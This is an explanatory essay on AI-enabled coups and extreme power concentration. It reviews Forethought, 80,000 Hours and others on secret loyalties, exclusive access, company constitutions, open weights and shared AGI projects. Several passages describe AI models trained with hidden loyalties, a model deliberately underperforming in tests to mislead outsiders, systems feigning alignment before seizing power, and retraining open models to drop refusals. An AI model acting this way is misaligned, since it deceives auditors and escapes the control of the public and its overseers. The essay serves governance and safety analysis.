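In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar gave the fullest account of how a seizure of power might work. They are concerned with AI that beats the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, far beyond any system that existed when they wrote. They argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, whereas an army of machines would have whatever loyalties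 its makers gave it.

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Suppose a country facing a hostile rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. Everyone is in a hurry, so the makers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. If the president later orders them to close the legislature, some of them may do it. He may not have planned this when he asked for obedience, since any leader would find obedient staff convenient.

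Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will press for them to respect the law. But it is hard to specify how they should behave instead. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each accuse the other of breaking the law, and a robot may not know enough to choose well between them. Generals may also dislike weapons that judge whether an order is legal.

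A secret loyalty would get round public pressure. A chief executive whose researchers are mostly AI systems could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them designed the software for military robots. This would have been hard to do in April 2025, because it would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might object, and tests would have caught the fairly crude deceptions that AI could then manage. Automating the research would remove most of the people who could notice and object. Detection methods will also improve, and Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one. It worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and less access to the company's training data. Tests at the time of purchase may also come too late, if the systems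 that built the product are already helping it to pass.

Someone with the best AI might not need loyal machines inside the army. They could hack the army's robots, or build weapons quickly without employing anyone who might report them. This route depends on exclusive access, because other people with the same AI could use it to defend themselves. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow as training costs rise and governments consider merging projects. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Access could also narrow inside a company if security rules kept ordinary employees away from the strongest systems while executives demanded unrestricted use. An executive with a secretly loyal model could tell it to do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

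These dangers reinforce one another, as Forethought illustrates with an invented story. In 2030 the American government merges its AI projects under a scientist called Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he secretly has every new system made loyal to himself. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and promises more rational government. He sounds much like the head of a lab planning a pivotal act, and he may well be sincere. He would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

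80,000 Hours describes another hypothetical scenario, this one without a coup. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and he drops the plan. By 2035 the company's executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to, because its advice already reflects their wishes. Nobody gives an order that a soldier or a robot ought to refuse, so rules against coups would do little to prevent this outcome. Preventing it would require people to notice that all their information came from the same source.

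Much of this might never happen. 80,000 Hours mentions that armies may be careful about autonomous weapons, and that slower companies may catch up with the leader. If progress depended less on very large training runs and more on letting models work longer on each problem, more companies could afford to compete. Forethought's first two dangers also require governments and armies to hand important work to machines, but the third doesn't, so it is the hardest to prevent through careful procurement.

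### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought recommends measures for AI developers and for governments. The table sorts the main ones by the danger each would do most to reduce.

| Danger | What developers could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups; have several independent teams test whether it does | Forbid partisan use of government AI; let no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup |
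| Secret loyalties | Audit the models, their training data and the training code; apply security rules to senior executives too | Buy military AI from several independent suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Share strong capabilities with several independent groups; disclose what internal models can do and how the company uses its computing power | Build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive; avoid a single national project unless other risks require it |

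These measures depend on one another, as buying from several suppliers shows. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of delivering robots with a secret loyalty. An army with one supplier then runs a 10 per cent risk, while an army with three has a 27 per cent chance that at least one batch is compromised but only about a 3 per cent chance that two or more are. Three suppliers are much safer than one if the honest robots would fight the others, but worse if they would stand aside and wait for orders, as human battalions have done. Teaching a robot to refuse an illegal order therefore isn't enough. Somebody also has to decide in advance when it should resist other robots, and it is alarming to leave such resistance to a machine.

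A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to cancel the safeguards against one. Forethought accepts this but thinks the safeguards would still help. Some, such as government oversight of a company, would be beyond any one person's power to remove. Others would be awkward to remove once they were working well and people understood why they existed. And many leaders would never think seriously about seizing power unless an opportunity appeared. Even very powerful people don't yet know who would end up in control, so nearly all of them have reason to support strict rules. That argument is persuasive while the leading companies are closely matched, but it will weaken once one person can see that he is winning.

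### A forecast of 23 per cent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written for Forethought's newsletter and posted to LessWrong on 26 November, an author using the name nonplus estimated about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

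| Routes to control by fewer than 25 people | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| All routes together | About 23% |
| Routes that involve a head of government, including the two largest | More than half of the total |
| Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company | About 8% |

In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The estimate for company leaders acting alone is lower, mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

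Measures against one of the main routes to seizing power can make the other more likely. People who mainly fear a foreign autocracy have a reason to speed up American AI and bring the companies closer to Washington, but that closeness could help a president and a company seize power together. People who mainly fear such an alliance have a reason to keep the two apart, even if this slows AI development somewhat. Amodei's coalition of democracies was a response to the threat from foreign autocracies. It does less to prevent an alliance between a president and a company, though allied governments might object if a member government abused its power.

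Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, is less confident that a government could stop a company. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), she argues that armies will need AI to protect them from other armies' AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and will come to depend on it completely. She considers this precarious even if the AI is aligned, particularly if one company pulls far ahead of competitors who are now only months behind. A government that bought its defences from that company would find it hard to use them against the company. Forethought's report on coups had named both the leaders of AI projects and heads of state among the people most likely to stage one.

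The figures rest heavily on personal judgement, because nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were finer-grained gut estimates. The author gives wide ranges. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a route needs four things to go wrong and each has a 60 per cent chance, the route has a 13 per cent chance. At 75 per cent each, it has a 32 per cent chance. There are no past superintelligences we could use to judge which is closer.

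The 23 per cent estimate also assumes that alignment succeeds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that if people built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. Someone who thought alignment had a 50 per cent chance of failing would have to halve the estimate, leaving about a 12 per cent risk from a small human group and a much larger risk from the AI itself. The estimate also doesn't cover the whole risk of concentrated power, because its threshold of 25 people leaves out a junta of 200 or a ruling class of 10,000.

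### Would a well-meaning ruler be good enough?

Most of the case against a coup concerns bad rulers, but Bostrom had imagined a singleton "of a good type". A longtermist might wonder how much would be lost if 25 decent people took control. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* takes an unusual approach to this question, at first setting aside fairness and legitimacy and addressing only how many different people should share power to get the best future.

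The essay supposes that some moral view is correct, that value keeps adding up as people put more resources to good use, and that hardly anyone will discover this view and devote themselves to it. It calls the few who do "bodhisattvas". "Rivals" also want vast resources, but for incompatible purposes, such as filling space with copies of themselves. Most people are "easygoers", who would be content if the Milky Way were full of flourishing humans and don't much mind what happens beyond it. If the powerful could trade, easygoers would buy the nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals would split nearly everything. In this model, the share of possible value that the future achieves is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals.

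If a group of thousands includes even one good person, that person can therefore add a great deal of value. In the essay's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The table below shows how the average share of value rises with the number of powerholders. The last column adds "destroyers", who would wreck everything if they could, at an assumed rate of one in 100,000.

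| People who share power | Average share of possible value | The same, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

The second column stops rising at 50 per cent because rivals are as common as bodhisattvas. In the third, adding people helps at first, since each new person is more likely to be good than catastrophic. Once the group probably includes a bodhisattva, each new person mostly adds a chance of disaster. The essay gives this column less weight than the second, on the grounds that one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy everything, because others would probably see it coming and prevent it.

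People with different values can also pool their money for things that none of them would buy alone. Suppose everyone cares a thousandth as much about some shared good, such as preserving life on other planets, as about their own projects. No one would give up a unit of wealth for it on their own. But if 5,000 people each agree to give a unit on condition that the others do, each loses one unit and gets the equivalent of five. In general, a deal is possible when the number of people is at least one divided by the weight they give the shared good. The author guesses that these weights are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one down to a millionth. If so, 25 rulers could fund fewer than a quarter of such goods, and a million could fund all of them.

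Rulers who disagree might also think better. A dictator surrounded by dependants and flattering AI would seldom hear a forceful case for changing his mind. Most of this benefit comes from going from one ruler to somewhere between ten and a hundred. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a rare view containing an insight the others lack, or someone who will have AI search every known system of values for such an insight. The author expects these gains to run out at around 10,000 people.

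Diversity has drawbacks besides the risk of a destroyer. People who want different things may fight or fail to coordinate. Factions might race to claim distant galaxies and waste much of what they won, and someone ruthless could threaten a catastrophe to extort concessions. Bostrom's original case for a singleton began from these problems.

The author estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, assuming they differ as much as people picked at random. That is far more than would take part in a coup and far fewer than the world's population. The author thinks the true figure is probably higher once fairness and the way people come to power are also considered. The estimate of 10,000 to a million is falsely precise, as the author more or less admits. The essay's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are runs from one person in four to one in a million, and at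 one in four a handful of rulers would do nearly as well as a crowd.

### The case for choosing the rulers carefully

That range gives defenders of a small group their best argument. The model picks powerholders at random, but nobody proposes choosing the world's rulers that way. Imagine 25 thoughtful people, of whom one in ten is likely to be a bodhisattva and one in ten a rival. By the same formula, they would achieve almost 50 per cent of the possible value on average, which is more than 10,000 people picked at random would, and a group that small would hardly ever include a destroyer. They could also stop races and suppress dangerous inventions. The main arguments against working on the problem, as listed by 80,000 Hours, include that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI and that the future might turn out all right anyway.

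The weak point is how the rulers would be chosen. People who gain power through a coup have shown that they are willing to carry one out, which does not suggest careful moral reflection. Forethought notes that many of the ways power becomes concentrated select for the wrong people. It also warns that a group that seizes power together, such as the staff of one lab, will tend to be close-knit and alike. If the 25 thoughtful people all agreed with one another, they would count as a single draw, and the 50 per cent would fall to 10. A fair procedure might pick a better group, but a society that could run one and make the winners respect its result would not need to accept a coup to get good rulers.

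An emergency might still justify temporary control by a few, as supporters of a pivotal act believed, but the rest of the world would need a way to make them give it up afterwards.

### Is a human takeover better than a machine takeover?

Some people doubt that human takeovers are worth distinguishing from AI takeovers. In *New 80k problem profile*, her post introducing the 80,000 Hours article, Hadshar reports the objection that most takeovers will involve both humans and AI seeking power, so the difference will look blurry at the time. Another objection is that who ends up in charge matters little, since most of the future's value is lost either way.

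The model of moral diversity shows why a longtermist might say that. In the essay's example, a ruler picked at random would achieve about 0.01 per cent of the possible value, which is very close to the zero that an AI with alien goals might achieve. But that figure counts the whole reachable universe. An easygoing dictator might give everyone on Earth a comfortable life and neglect the distant galaxies, which would be far better than extinction for anyone alive today. How bad a human takeover is therefore depends largely on whether value keeps adding up without limit, an assumption that Cremer and Kemp thought most people don't share. The essay also says this assumption is plausibly wrong.

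A human ruler could be worse than an AI, however. An AI that cares nothing for people might kill them because they are in the way, but a cruel ruler might keep them alive to make them suffer. With AI guards, he would never have to worry about a mutiny.

Anyone planning a takeover also has to trust the AI that carries it out. Forethought suggests that a coup leader might use systems that only pretend to be aligned. The coup could succeed at first, but the systems could later take power for themselves. By then, the leader would have got rid of most of the people who could have helped to stop them. This risk gives even a selfish leader a reason to hesitate, but only if he understands how uncertain alignment is.

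Guarding against an AI seizing power conflicts in one way with guarding against its operator doing so. An AI that always obeys its operator is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is more useful to an operator who wants to. An AI that refuses some orders protects people against the operator, but it has to use its own judgement about which orders to refuse.

### The companies' written rules

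AI companies have begun to write down how their models should handle requests to help seize power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control. Its reasoning is close to Ball's. Such seizures used to need many people's cooperation, and Claude should see itself as one of those who can withhold it. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it.

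The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, placed more of the responsibility on the company. In them, OpenAI committed to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used. It said it wouldn't allow people to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life, and it listed mass surveillance among the harms its models should never assist.

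Both documents partly follow Forethought's April 2025 recommendation that such texts forbid helping with coups. Anthropic's rule more directly addresses the danger of a leader with obedient staff, because it covers the company's own executives. Written rules cannot prevent secret loyalties, though, because someone who trained one into a model would not put it in the constitution. The rules may also not apply to every copy of a model. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can already use "helpful-only" versions with few safety restrictions, and an executive planning to seize power would presumably choose one of those.

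A rule that lets the AI judge legitimacy also worries people who want humans to stay in charge. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Axios reported in late 2026 that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view they said was common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering free will to AI, and said legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Responding to the wider dispute in *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that most companies have no better plan than letting AI take charge, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. An AI that refuses to help with a coup is far from governing, but one that could reliably stop any coup would have a good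 deal of power itself.

It is also unclear who makes a company keep its rules. The company writes them, trains the models on them, tests the results and can change the text. Obsolete points out that Anthropic once worked with a nonprofit to have about 1,000 Americans suggest changes to Claude's constitution, but the company alone decides what to do with such suggestions, and nobody asked the participants whether to build the technology. Amodei has said that representative government might one day have input into the constitution, but that legislatures are currently too slow. He has also said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he expects to take years to set up.

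Until then, governments may instead use their position as customers to ask for fewer restrictions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for this kind of risk. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 adds little enforcement. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the columnist James Görgen objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. To check for secret loyalties, an outside inspector would need access to the models, their training data and the unrestricted internal versions. A company's promise to follow its own constitution doesn't give anyone a right to that access.

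## Many developers or one shared project: the designs and their dangers, 2023 to 2026

A company's written rules restrain its AI only as long as the company wants them to. Some writers therefore looked for arrangements in which no single company or government would hold so much power. Some proposals spread capable AI among so many people and organisations that nobody can dominate the rest. Others allow that a single project may build the most powerful systems, but divide control of it among several countries or many shareholders.

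### Protection without a protector

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He thought advanced AI might kill everyone, but he distrusted plans to put one group in charge of it. In nine Twitter polls, he had asked his followers whether they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. The group varied between companies, governments and international bodies, and most respondents chose delay every time. Many of his followers care about decentralised software, so the polls show little about the wider public.

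Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive, though he lets it stand for decentralised and democratic too. He argues that small communities can protect themselves without a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped a loose federation stay independent. If attack is easy, people must either live in danger or obey a protector. Like Bostrom, he therefore wants societies to speed up inventions that make defence easier, but he prefers protection that works without anyone in charge.

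An engineered disease illustrates the difference. The neck tags that Bostrom imagined might catch the attacker, but somebody has to run the surveillance system and could misuse it. Buterin prefers air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, early detection in wastewater and faster vaccines. Filters work equally well under a good or bad government. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters and lamps prevent 70 per cent of infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out, even if nobody learns who started it.

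He has similar hopes for computers and public debate. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove one fact, such as being over eighteen, without revealing anything else. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter, shows a correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so no editor has to decide.

Nobody knows whether every dangerous invention has a defence of this kind, and Buterin did not claim that filters and secure software would stop a superintelligence. He doubted that many superintelligences would balance each other for long, and suggested that people might have to connect their brains closely to computers to keep a say. Although he wanted to avoid central authority, in a follow-up essay in January 2025 he considered giving it one power, an emergency "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.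 Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines without shutting down everyone's.

### Plural AI

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) wants to spread AI itself, whereas Buterin mainly wanted to spread protection. Ramez Naam is a computer scientist and novelist who worked at Microsoft for thirteen years. His family left Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three, and he has said that people from totalitarian countries tend to fear concentrated power over AI more than dispersed power.

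Naam thinks competition can last because language models lack the features that tied customers to an operating system. People needed the same system as everyone else to share programs, but they can switch AI models very easily. He prefers several competing companies to one laboratory. He also values models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, because they make a monopoly even harder. He would like developers to use their AI systems to check each other's, which extends Davidson and Hadshar's argument about rival engineers. Easy switching stops a company from trapping its customers, but the company can still keep its best model for its own research, which is how Forethought expected a dangerous lead to grow.

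Naam, in *Two AI futures to choose from*, compares a singleton built by whoever got there first with a messy plural world. He asks for extremely strong evidence from those who say AI is too dangerous to spread. The fear of runaway AI, he argues, comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history shows the dangers of concentrated power. He is right about the history, but past technologies are weak evidence about machines that could act without people. Both choices are also hard to reverse, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded and a singleton would be difficult to remove. Each side can therefore reasonably demand strong evidence before the other goes ahead.

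When interviewers asked Naam what would change his mind, he said he would have to really believe that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Yudkowsky would say that a sufficiently advanced model meets this condition, but Naam did not say what evidence would convince him. His condition also leaves out the dangers that a person might use a model to kill millions and that many models might together cause harm that none would cause alone.

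### Dangerous abilities in many hands

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that a deeper understanding of the world gives people ever more power both to improve it and to damage it. With open weights, the damage might happen like this:

1. A company trains a model that could help someone to hack a power grid or make a virus, and teaches it to refuse such requests.
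2. The company publishes the weights.
3. Somebody retrains the model until it no longer refuses, and shares the new version.
4. The company cannot withdraw the model or see who is using it.
5. The model reaches someone who is both willing and able to cause a catastrophe.

The last step becomes likely once enough people have the model. If one person in a million would use it to cause a catastrophe, giving it to a million people has a 63 per cent chance of reaching at least one such person, and giving it to five million has a 99 per cent chance. Bostrom described this kind of easy mass destruction in his vulnerable world hypothesis.

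Naam replies that defenders get the same tools. A hospital can use an open model to find the flaws in its software before a criminal does. He expects defence to win eventually in computer security, but thinks break-ins will get worse first because attackers adapt faster than defenders make repairs. He adds that many attackers now trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping weights secret would not end the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives another reason not to panic. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, so if companies learned to align their own systems, a rogue open model would face stronger opponents.

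Six months is a long time in computer security, where a company can send out a patch overnight, even if some customers are slow to install it. It is very little time to prepare for a new disease, since refitting the ventilation in schools and offices would take years. The reply is much stronger for hacking than for biology, unless governments install Buterin's filters before the dangerous ability spreads.

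The argument became a public dispute in July 2026, when companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter in favour of open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, Anthropic's condition would exclude the best open models.

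Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. He is right, since a law that never restricts a model cannot stop a dangerous one. A narrower law could restrict a few models and leave thousands unrestricted, but supporters of open weights would then have to trust whoever decided which ones to restrict.

### How competition could go wrong with nobody in charge

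A world of many AI systems could also end badly without any criminals. Critch described how in March 2021, a year before his criticism of pivotal acts, in a LessWrong post called *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. The story he tells goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies buy AI tools to help their managers make decisions.
2. Companies that let the AI decide alone work faster and undercut those that wait for human approval.
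3. Boards replace managers with AI, because investors and customers desert the companies that don't.
4. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, in deals too fast and complicated for people to follow.
5. They keep growing, and begin to use up things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they can no longer stop the companies.

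No AI in this story has to hate people or plan a takeover. Critch argues that the result does not depend on which companies take part, because a company that keeps its human managers loses its customers to a competitor that automates. Suppose 99 of 100 equally large companies keep human managers and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the other automates and grows by 30 per cent. In about 20 years, the automated company is as large as the other 99 combined. If it grew by 10 per cent a year instead, this would take about 70 years, which would give governments much more time to react.

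Paul Christiano gave what is probably the best reply, that the story depends largely on a failure of alignment. The companies' owners need oxygen, so AI managers that did what their owners wanted would warn them that it was running out and help them negotiate a limit. Critch could answer that a faithful manager might give the warning and still be unable to act on it, because any company that stopped alone would fail. This is the same problem as the arms race, with companies in place of states. But governments can tax or ban what companies do, so Critch's story also depends on governments failing, perhaps because companies can move abroad or because officials depend on them.

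Christiano's reply is persuasive about the ending, because people who are running out of water have strong reason to act. It is less persuasive if people stay comfortable while they lose influence.

### Losing influence while getting richer

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes that case. It argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well partly because they could not work without them. AI could remove this dependence as follows:

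1. AI does most work more cheaply than people can, so wages become a smaller part of all income, and businesses pay less attention to what workers want to buy.
2. AI produces more of the news, entertainment and company that people consume, so ideas can spread without appealing to human creators or serving human interests.
3. The state needs its citizens' taxes and cooperation less, for the reasons Ball gave.
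4. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Rich companies pay for campaigns against redistribution, media made by AI influence voters, and a state that doesn't need workers has less reason to protect their incomes.

People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Suppose workers earn 60 per cent of a country's income, and then AI multiplies total income by ten while the workers' share falls to 10 per cent. They would earn two-thirds more than before, but their share of spending would be a sixth of what it was. A business or political party that caters to whoever has the most money would give them much less attention.

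One reply is that people can own the machines and keep their votes. Citizens could tax AI companies, pay everyone a share of the profits and consult AI advisers that understood politics better than most ministers. Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Many of their governments have used the money to avoid answering to their citizens, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one and has a large public fund. This suggests that citizens should secure their share while the state still needs them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing and limiting the influence of AI, but they do not claim to have a complete plan.

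One project that sold AI workers to everyone could cause the same loss as many competing developers. Competition makes the loss harder to stop, because a country that insists on human judges and officials may fall behind one that automates those jobs. A single controller could slow everyone down, but with that much power it would have little need of anyone's cooperation.

### A precedent in satellites

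A shared project is meant to be able to slow AI development, as a single controller could, without giving one country or person the power to rule. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar offer Intelsat as a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology to build a global network of communications satellites alone. It chose to build one with its allies because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because the alternative seemed to be a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T.

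In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to develop a satellite communications network. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, which would own the network while COMSAT managed it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

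A country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members could hold at most 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them for ever.

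The United States accepted that the terms would later become less favourable. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's role as manager. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a small group of allies can set up a large project quickly if they postpone the hardest questions. They also note that AGI has greater military importance, and that private companies own most of the chips. The allies have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, because the United States depends on a Dutch company for the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that a shared AGI project would be a good idea.

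### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill gave a tentative yes to that question in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which included a draft treaty. The nine founding members of his "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Other countries and large companies could join later by buying equity. He left Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join.

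| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half shared equally and half by population | 10% |
| Countries and companies that invest later | 23% |

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would attempt on their own. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that in exchange for a lead long enough to let the project stop at dangerous moments. Katzke and Futerman would object that such a lead might make China attack. MacAskill's answer is to give other countries a reason to leave the project alone. A country that stopped training the most advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the project's profits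 and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate that country's sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI and its products.

He prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the whole world, partly because the United States would never accept the latter. Forethought's note on world government adds that moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding it to all eight billion people multiplies the number by only 80. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. These are reasonable points about the risk of tyranny, but comparing the numbers this way assumes that everyone a government represents shares in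 its power. A board of governors would make the decisions, and most of humanity would have no vote for anyone on it.

### Could the partners restrain the United States?

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions, so that the project could work quickly and the United States would agree to it. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the AI's constitution, which should forbid loyalty to any one country or person.

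Companies that buy equity get no votes. If MacAskill's two-thirds threshold counted only voting shares, and only the founding members held them, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78 per cent. Only the rule requiring support from five other founding members would then stop it from winning any major vote alone. MacAskill's summary of the design includes that rule, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote.

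MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights so that six founding members must cooperate to unlock them.

One method for this is Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Anyone with two points on the line can draw it and read off the height, but someone with only one point learns nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves need more points, so the project could give each of the nine founding members one point on a curve that takes six to draw. But a computer has to unlock the weights to run the model,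 so splitting the key protects stored copies better than working ones. MacAskill also concedes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the note, that the United States might refuse to let others hold kill switches over its data centres. He suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

These measures protect member states from one another more than they protect the public from the project's managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* goes further in protecting the public. It proposes a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for dealing with a power grab from inside the project.

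Like Intelsat, the project would begin under interim rules. The members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. America's allies in Intelsat could expect their bargaining position to improve, because the American lead in satellites would shrink. After AGI, the American lead might grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence, so the interim rules could in effect become permanent.

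### What the project would monopolise

In the summary of MacAskill's design, members would ban all training of the most advanced models outside the project. He proposes a narrower monopoly in the draft treaty and in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. It covers only models that pass a computing threshold and are also designed to automate AI research or chip design, or to help produce something as dangerous as an engineered virus. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ calculations.

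MacAskill singles out AI research because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from it. Once AI can improve AI, a small lead might become a decisive advantage, and AI systems might go from controllable to uncontrollable within months. A company could still train a large model to find cancers in scans, but it would need the project's permission and oversight, perhaps with the project's inspectors on its staff. MacAskill thinks the rule is enforceable because only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, and they could make plenty of money without breaking it.

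MacAskill also wants governments to pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiating treaties. Rivals could have these too, since both sides benefit from an AI that finds a treaty they both like. Outsiders would then have less reason to race. He admits that the rules might miss some dangerous abilities, and that someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work.

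MacAskill describes the design as work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong, and does not currently plan to continue this line of research. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that software improvements alone would produce only a modest leap in AI ability and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes reduce the benefit of a monopoly without removing the danger of concentrated power.

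### Bostrom's shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes sharing control of AGI through the stock market. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host country would promise not to seize the companies. He describes this as basically the status quo with improvements, and says he is not highly confident in it.

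He argues that property law is older and better tested than any organisation people could invent for AGI. Foreign investors would have a peaceful way to benefit from an American company, and so slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would oppose a government takeover. The company could make a seizure harder still by putting data centres in several countries, and by having its American ones shut down unless they regularly received signed messages from enough foreign governments.

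Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. His model would therefore be slightly less unequal, and taxes would spread the profits further.

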